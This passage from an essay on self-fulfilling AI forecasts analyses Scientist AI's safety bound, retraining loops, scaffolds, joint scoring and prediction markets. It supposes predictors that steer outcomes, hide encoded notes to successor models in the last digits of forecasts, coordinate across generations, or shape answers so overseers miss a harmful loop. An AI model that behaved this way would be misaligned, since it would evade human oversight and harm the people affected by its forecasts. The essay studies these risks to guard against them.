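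C may be small because training gets no information about which predictors are dangerous, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. The argument from generality challenges this, because C could be large without anyone rewarding steering if models that plan are easier for training to find than other models with the same loss. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not confirm the claim.

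A simpler result does not require C to be small. With enough computing power, the trained predictor approaches the posterior, so it is safe in the limit if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. However, the guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small permitted risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.01, and the increases add, the total increase is about 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into a 2% risk. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole series of answers is safe.

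### Harms that the bound leaves out

The bound covers only harm from a predictor's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues exclude uncoordinated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and harm by people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor. They also exclude hostile questions, datasets chosen to cause a particular effect, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. The paper is theoretical and gives only requirements for labelling the training data.

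A less obvious limit is that the posterior also determines which predictors count as dangerous. A predictor is dangerous, by this definition, if deploying it has a high enough posterior probability of causing harm, given the dataset. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, the guardrail will probably let the answer through, and the predictor will count as safe under the theorem.

Self-fulfilling predictions can leave this kind of gap in the data. After the hospital that rations radiotherapy retrains its model, its recent records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours. An honest predictor trained only on those records could predict that denying such patients treatment does little harm.

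### One training run and the next

Bengio and colleagues let developers record the effects of deployment and add them to a larger dataset for a later run, but they don't let those effects feed back into the run that produced the predictor. So each run has a fixed dataset, and the series of runs is a retraining loop.

Some of the guarantee carries over. If every run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, regardless of what happened in earlier runs, then 100 runs have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of producing any. But it is hard to ensure that earlier runs don't raise the risk. Developers often save money by starting from the previous model's parameters. R then no longer describes random networks, and a bad predictor could be the starting point for its successor. The dataset also has to be a neutral record, but earlier predictors have helped shape it.

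A series of predictors may be unsafe even when every run meets its bound, because the definition of danger compares deploying the current predictor with making no predictions from now on, in a world that earlier predictors have already changed. Suppose the limit is an increase of 1 in the log-odds of some lasting harm, and each of ten generations adds 0.5. None of these predictors is dangerous by the definition, and the theorem holds for each one. Together they raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and turns a one-in-10,000 risk into one of about 1.5%.

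One objection to this approach is that a predictor could pass information to later versions of itself through its answers and their effects. It has no memory between questions, but people publish its answers, act on them and write down what happened, and the next predictor is trained on what they wrote. For instance, a predictor could encode a message in the last digits of its wheat forecasts.

No training run rewards a predictor for hiding notes to later predictors in the digits of its forecasts. Its dataset is already complete while it is learning, so a note can't improve its score. Training wouldn't teach a later predictor to follow the note either, since that predictor's dataset would record only that an earlier system had announced certain digits. But training would hardly discourage notes, because under the quadratic score, moving an accurate forecast by 0.0001 lowers its expected score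 by only one hundred-millionth of a point.

This is a good reply to the worry about deliberate messages, provided that training has produced an honest model. Rubi and Johannes describe a model for which the reply would fail. Such a model reasons that similar systems, including its predecessors and successors, will make the same choice it does. It might then accept a slightly worse score on one answer, because if they all do this, they all get easier questions. On historical data, it would answer exactly as an honest model does, so the reply depends on training rarely producing such models.

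The reply doesn't address cases where one model influences the next without anyone writing a message. The lender's loan records carried each model's effect to the next in this way, and the default rate still doubled.

The lender's loop also casts doubt on the claim that harm needs selection. Bengio and colleagues compare a harmful outcome to a needle in a haystack, which a system can find reliably only if something signals that it is getting closer. In retraining, the gap between the forecast and the outcome provides that signal. Each refit of the lender's model reduced the gap, and its scores for thousands of borrowers rose together because the borrowers all reacted in the same way. Although a plot to disable an off switch is still a needle in a haystack, a retraining loop can reach a self-consistent forecast every time, whether or not that forecast is harmful.

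Scientist AI should do better than the lender's model because it treats its own announcements as causes. Its early records would pair different scores with different default rates, and from these it could calculate that 20% of borrowers would default if it gave them a score of 20%. If the dataset also covered the years of flat interest rates, it could report that only 10% would default without any scores.

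Once the retraining loop has settled, it produces no new evidence of how borrowers react to different scores. Every new record pairs a 20% score with a 20% default rate, and the records from before the loop settled describe the borrowers of years ago. If borrowers have since begun to react differently, the recent data doesn't show it. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately setting up small cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. That would help a predictor learn how announcing predictions affects outcomes in general, though perhaps not how strongly a given group of borrowers reacts this year.

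Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle's answers can influence its training data even if it is trained only on questions whose answers were hidden. Someone who gets no answer will probably ask again in different words. If the oracle answers the second version, that answer will affect the outcome, and therefore the training data for the first version.

### Drift and selection between generations

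Drift occurs when each predictor learns from data that its predecessors influenced, and nobody compares the predictors' results. Selection between generations occurs when somebody keeps, copies or drops predictors based on their results after deployment. This can bring back the incentive to steer even if every training run follows the rules meant to remove it.

Suppose 100 towns each have a newspaper that forecasts a run on the local bank. Forecasts of 20% and 95% are both self-consistent, and retraining has settled on 20% in half the towns and 95% in the other half. With drift alone, they stay where they are. But the expected loss is 0.16 at 20% and only 0.05 at 95%. Now suppose that a publisher owns all the newspapers, and each year it replaces the models in the ten towns with the worst records with copies from the towns with the best. The copies bring their forecasts with them, and depositors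 react. If records match these averages, all 100 banks will face a 95% risk after five years. (The numbers are invented.)

Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid developers to choose future predictors based on the results of deploying earlier ones. The rule doesn't cover customers who switch to the oracle with the best record, or rival companies that copy it, because they aren't part of anyone's training process. Developers would also find the rule hard to follow. A company that scraps a design because the deployed version performed badly is selecting on live results, but ignoring those results would be irresponsible. The company could at least compare the designs on the same set of outcomes, as the lender could with its three models.

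The selection may also act on people. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) models repeated learning as natural selection among groups of users, who may respond to accurate predictions by using a service more or inviting their friends. Suppose a service starts with two equally large groups, and the group it predicts well grows by 10% a year while the other shrinks by 10%. After five years, the first group makes up 73% of users, and each new model learns mostly from them. The service's average accuracy rises partly because people it predicted badly have left, even though no training run rewarded a model for driving them away.

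### Motive and outcome

Some influence remains even if every predictor in the series is honest and nobody selects among them. One view is that designers should accept this and concentrate on removing the incentive to steer. Useful answers change what people do, so a ban on influence would rule them out. LawZero likewise says that its training should produce neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but won't produce a saint. The predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle without caring about the principle, which LawZero considers an advantage.

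The best argument that the absence of a steering incentive is enough is that a predictor without one doesn't resist correction. If the lender notices the loop and goes back to flat interest rates, defaults fall to 10% and the next model predicts 10%. A capable predictor that gained from the loop could have a reason to give answers that kept the lender from noticing. It would become more dangerous as it became more capable, while a predictor with no incentive to steer would mainly become more accurate.

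Rubi and Johannes add a reason for mild optimism about self-consistent forecasts. If people learn from a forecast that their plans will end badly for them, they will usually change their plans, and the forecast won't come true. So the forecasts that do come true should tend to look acceptable to the people who act on them. They note exceptions, such as selling shares when the market is forecast to fall, which makes sense for each investor but brings about the fall. A larger gap in this argument is that the people who act on a forecast are often not the people it harms, as when a lender acts on a credit score and the borrower pays a higher rate.

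On the other view, the effect on the borrower is what matters. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that people are right to be suspicious of such predictions even though they are true. They quote the lawyers Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who warn that credit scores can end up "creating the financial distress they claim merely to indicate". Citron and Pasquale conclude that a scoring system with this power needs a moral justification. Neither the harm nor the demand for a justification depends on whether anyone intended the effect.

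King and Mertens attribute typical self-fulfilling prophecies to mistakes about how a prediction relates to what it predicts. The lender makes such a mistake when it treats a 20% default rate as a fact about its borrowers, although its own scores caused half the defaults. So people can be at fault for the effects of a predictor that has no motives, because they could have checked what it was doing.

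Focusing on incentives helps in deciding how to train an oracle, but much less in deciding which questions to ask it. Whether the oracle's remaining influence is tolerable depends on how strongly people react to an answer, whether their reactions last, and how bad the self-consistent outcomes are. Removing the incentive to steer changes none of these. An oracle without that incentive could safely forecast an asteroid's path but still cause a disaster by forecasting a bank run.

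## Choosing among self-consistent predictions and limiting their influence

Retraining takes the newspaper's bank-run forecast to 10% or 90% depending on where it started, and nobody chooses which. Developers could choose deliberately, or try to ensure that only one self-consistent answer exists. They could also make predictors compete, or directly reduce the influence of the answers. Most of these measures make the oracle less useful.

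### Choosing on purpose

In the Scientist AI design, the predictor only estimates probabilities. A separate layer of code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides what to publish. Consequence-invariant training applies to the predictor but not to the scaffold, which may take consequences into account as long as it follows explicit rules that people can audit.

Suppose a city wants to publish the chance that its petrol stations will run dry this weekend (the numbers are invented). A forecast below 50% reassures drivers, and the chance of a shortage is then 10%. A forecast of 50% or more sends them out to fill their tanks, and the chance is 80%. If the city publishes nothing, a few worried drivers fill up anyway and the chance is 15%. The scaffold would go through these steps:

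1. It asks the predictor how likely a shortage would be if the city announced 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%.
2. It keeps the announcements that match the predictor's answer, which are 10% and 80%.
3. It picks one by a rule that the designers wrote in advance, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted chance of a specified harm. If the harm is a shortage, it picks 10%.
4. It compares publishing that answer with publishing nothing. The log-odds of a shortage are −2.20 after a forecast of 10% and −1.73 after silence, so publishing lowers the risk and the forecast goes out.

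If 80% had been the only self-consistent prediction, publishing it would have raised the log-odds by 3.12. A guardrail against increases of 0.5 or more would have blocked it.

The last step measures influence, which the self-consistency test can't do. The lender's score of 20% is self-consistent, but it raises the log-odds of default by 0.81 compared with giving no score, so the same guardrail would block it.

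The guardrail can also leave the city without a forecast. If the chance of a shortage without a forecast were 5%, even the 10% forecast would raise the log-odds of a shortage by 0.75, so the scaffold would withhold both forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious option, and say that cases where silence is itself risky need separate analysis. Regular forecasts are one such case. If the city publishes a forecast every Friday, drivers will notice when it doesn't. Suppose the missing forecast alarms them enough to raise the chance of a shortage to 75%. Publishing a forecast of 80% would then raise the log-odds by only 0.29, so it would pass the guardrail.

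If no answer is self-consistent, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. For the drivers who ignore jam forecasts below 50% and act on all others, the closest is a forecast of 50%. A jam then happens 20% of the time, so even the best available answer is off by 30 points.

The search takes little computation for one probability but much more for many. A forecast of ten probabilities, in steps of one percentage point, has about 10²⁰ possible values, and the results of Anagnostides and colleagues rule out a fast method that always works. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to find stable random mixtures of models with exponentially fewer deployments, without assuming that people react smoothly. But a mixture only has to be right on average, so it doesn't give the scaffold a list of accurate answers to choose from.

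### Who writes the rule

Bengio and colleagues leave designers to define harm. They admit that this is very difficult, and that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is adequate here, because the definition affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis.

That seems too optimistic if the scaffold also uses the definition to choose between answers. Gaps in the definition matter little when the choice is between two petrol forecasts. They matter much more when there are thousands of self-consistent written reports, because the one with the lowest predicted harm may be bad in some way the definition leaves out.

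The rule also makes whoever wrote it responsible for the outcome. Suppose a house-price forecast has two self-consistent answers, a rise of 8% and no change. Homeowners would prefer the first and people hoping to buy would prefer the second. The result of retraining would depend on the first forecast published, whereas under the scaffold the person who wrote the rule has decided between the two groups.

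Treutlein and Hudson preferred an accidental outcome to one that an oracle chose for its own goals, but a third option is for people to choose. People can read a published rule, object to it and get it changed, which they can't do with an accident. But a government or company that can choose which economic forecasts come true has a power that others will want to capture. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system as a whole may be an agent even though the predictor isn't, but they claim that the system's goals would be in code that people can inspect.

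### Leaving only one self-consistent answer

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* suggests using a predictor only where there is a single self-consistent answer and it is a desirable one. A response function whose slope stays below 1 in absolute value has only one, so one approach is to weaken the reaction. The newspaper could show its bank-run forecast to only some depositors. Suppose the others behave as if there were no forecast, and the risk of a run is the weighted average of the two groups' risks. (This is generous, since depositors watch one another.) The steepest slope of the original curve is 1.245, so showing the forecast to 80% of depositors brings it just below 1. The self-consistent forecast then depends on how risky the bank would be without any forecast:

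| Chance of a run without a forecast | Forecast if 80% see it | Forecast if 50% see it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 34% | 53% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 65% | 73% | 66% |

When 80% of depositors read the forecast, each row has only one self-consistent prediction, but a five-point change in the bank's underlying risk moves that prediction by 13 or 26 points. A single self-consistent prediction can therefore still have a large influence. Keeping that influence small requires a slope well below 1, which here means keeping half the depositors uninformed while the other half can withdraw their money first.

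The only self-consistent prediction may not be a good one. The lender's 20% was the only self-consistent score, and it doubled the default rate. Weakening the reaction to the forecast further would move the outcome closer to what would have happened without a forecast, which helps only if that outcome was acceptable.

Penalising large predictions, as in the video example, would make forecasts wrong even for events they can't affect. If the penalty is a quarter of the squared forecast, an event with a fixed 70% chance gets a forecast of 56%.

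### Making predictors compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* removes the incentive to steer outcomes by scoring predictors against each other. Its example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the actual chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Retraining never settles, because each forecast leads to the decision that makes it wrong. A single predictor that maximised its score would predict exactly 70%, so the patients would get no extra care and 90% of them would die.

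The hospital could ask for two forecasts instead, one for each decision. Self-consistency is then no longer a problem, because a forecast of what happens with extra care doesn't depend on whether the hospital provides it. But a single predictor would still get a lower expected loss by giving a false forecast for the better action, as in the earlier example with two actions. If it forecasts a 95% chance of death with extra care, the hospital withholds the care, and the predictor's expected quadratic loss is 0.09 instead of 0.16.

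Now suppose the hospital consults two predictors and gives each its own score minus the other's. For each decision, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast, then chooses the decision that looks better. If both predictors give the false forecast about extra care, they tie at zero. If one switches to the accurate forecast, the hospital provides the care and 20% of the patients die. The accurate predictor's expected loss is 0.16 and the other's is 0.72, so the accurate one gains 0.56. Exaggerating the benefits of care also lowers a predictor's score. A predictor that forecast a 5% death rate would lose about 0.02 to an accurate rival.

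This works because the loss from the outcome's unpredictability, q(1 − q), is the same for both predictors. It cancels when the hospital subtracts one score from the other, so neither predictor gains from making outcomes more predictable. The earlier method for removing this term from a single predictor's score needed at least two independent outcomes for each forecast, but comparing two predictors requires only one.

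The main theorem covers any number of possible actions and two or more predictors, provided that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Honest forecasting is then an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are accurate. The proof relies on every predictor having an expected score of zero in equilibrium. If false forecasts led to a worse choice, some predictor could get a positive expected score by forecasting honestly, so those forecasts could not be an equilibrium.

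The paper also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this result. Honesty is therefore unlikely to arise from competition that developers didn't design for it. The method is practical for long lists of actions because the decision maker can repeatedly split the list in half and compare the halves, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

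The experiments used a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a random neural network set the true probabilities. Training was designed to let predictors learn from their effect on the decision. A predictor trained alone became very accurate about the actions taken, because it had learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable ones. Its forecasts across all actions improved early on but then got worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both the forecasts across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

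Another experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer which action was chosen. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the same model reduced this steering faster and further than just removing the incentive to steer. The paper tentatively suggests that the more accurate version gains by getting a wrongly rejected action chosen, which corrects misleading predictions learned earlier that would otherwise stay untested.

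Even with these guarantees, forecasts for actions that the hospital doesn't take can still be wrong. Choosing at random among the actions it would be willing to take would give the predictors an incentive to be accurate about those too, but the hospital would sometimes take the second-best action. Two predictors may also make the same mistake if both learned from records in which no such patient ever received extra care, and then neither scores worse than the other.

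The listed actions also have to cover every way the forecast could matter. In the paper's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, so a predictor could still influence what the diner orders there. Listing the actions is even harder for a bank run, which depends on the separate decisions of thousands of depositors.

### Markets with many small traders

A prediction market can handle forecasts that the public reacts to directly. In the version that *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) describes, each trader in turn replaces the market's current forecast with a new one and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. The trader can't change the old score, so subtracting it doesn't affect which forecast is best for the trader. If each trader reports only once and the forecasts don't affect the outcome, traders expect to earn the most by reporting honestly.

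The supplement to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* analyses a simplified market whose forecast does affect the outcome. All traders report at once, and the market's forecast is an average weighted by their capital. Under the quadratic score, a trader with a share w of the capital does best when

p − q = w × f′ × (p − 1/2),

where p is the trader's report, q is the true probability and f′ is the slope of the response at the market's forecast. This is the earlier formula for a lone forecaster's error, multiplied by w. A trader with 1% of the capital therefore gains almost nothing from steering. If all traders are small enough, the market's forecast is close to self-consistent.

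One large trader can make the market's forecast inaccurate. Suppose one trader in a market on the biased coin with f(p) = 0.575 + 0.25p holds 90% of the capital, and many tiny traders share the rest. The large trader reports 87.7%, which moves the market's forecast to 86.8%. The coin then lands heads 79.2% of the time, which is what the tiny traders report. Readers would get a more accurate forecast from the tiny traders than from the market, but if everyone followed the tiny traders, their reports would start to affect the coin.

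AI could make this problem common. A thousand trading accounts that all run the same model, and take one another's behaviour into account, would in practice act as one large trader. The analysis also assumes that traders know how people will react and care only about their score. Someone who has bet heavily against a bank elsewhere may be happy to lose money in the market if that helps start a run on it.

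Even an ideal market doesn't choose between self-consistent forecasts. A bank-run market could settle near 10% or near 90%.

### Limiting questions and audiences

Asking only about things the answer can't affect, such as comets, would rule out most questions people have about society. A less drastic restriction is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Developers can train for this by hiding some answers until the outcomes are known and training only on those cases. The forum comment *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* explains that this stops training from rewarding self-fulfilling prophecies, but also objects that a superintelligent model could work out that such prophecies exist without encountering one in training.

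Forecasts of this kind suit warnings, such as the collision alarm. They are less useful to someone who needs to know what will happen after publication, as when the 80% jam forecast kept most drivers off the road.

The lender could use the same method by charging some randomly chosen borrowers the old flat rate and training only on them. Its model would then keep predicting 10%, and 14% of the borrowers it scored would default. The loop would raise defaults by four percentage points instead of ten, but every score would be four points too low.

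Limiting the audience has a different drawback. A newspaper could send its bank-run forecast only to the central bank so that depositors couldn't react to it, but they would also lose the warning. And a small audience doesn't guarantee small influence, because one central banker's response may matter more than that of 10,000 readers. A leaked forecast might also cause more alarm than a published one.

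### Withholding answers at random

Withholding predictions at random also measures their influence, as the randomised trials of medical models do. If the lender left 100 randomly chosen borrowers unscored, the standard error of their default rate would be about three percentage points, small enough to detect the ten-point effect of its scores. Detecting a one-point effect equally clearly would take about 10,000 unscored borrowers. The guardrail could also use the results as an up-to-date estimate of what happens without a prediction, which a retraining loop no longer provides once it has settled.

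If the lender withheld predictions at random, though, it would lend to some people without knowing their risk. A hospital that did the same with readmission forecasts would deny some patients follow-up care that could have kept them at home, and the better the forecasts work, the harder that is to justify.

The comparison also fails if the forecast affects people who never received it. A newspaper that covers hundreds of banks could withhold its forecasts for some of them, but if one bank's failure frightens depositors everywhere, the difference between banks with and without published forecasts will understate the newspaper's influence. A single national election has no comparison group.
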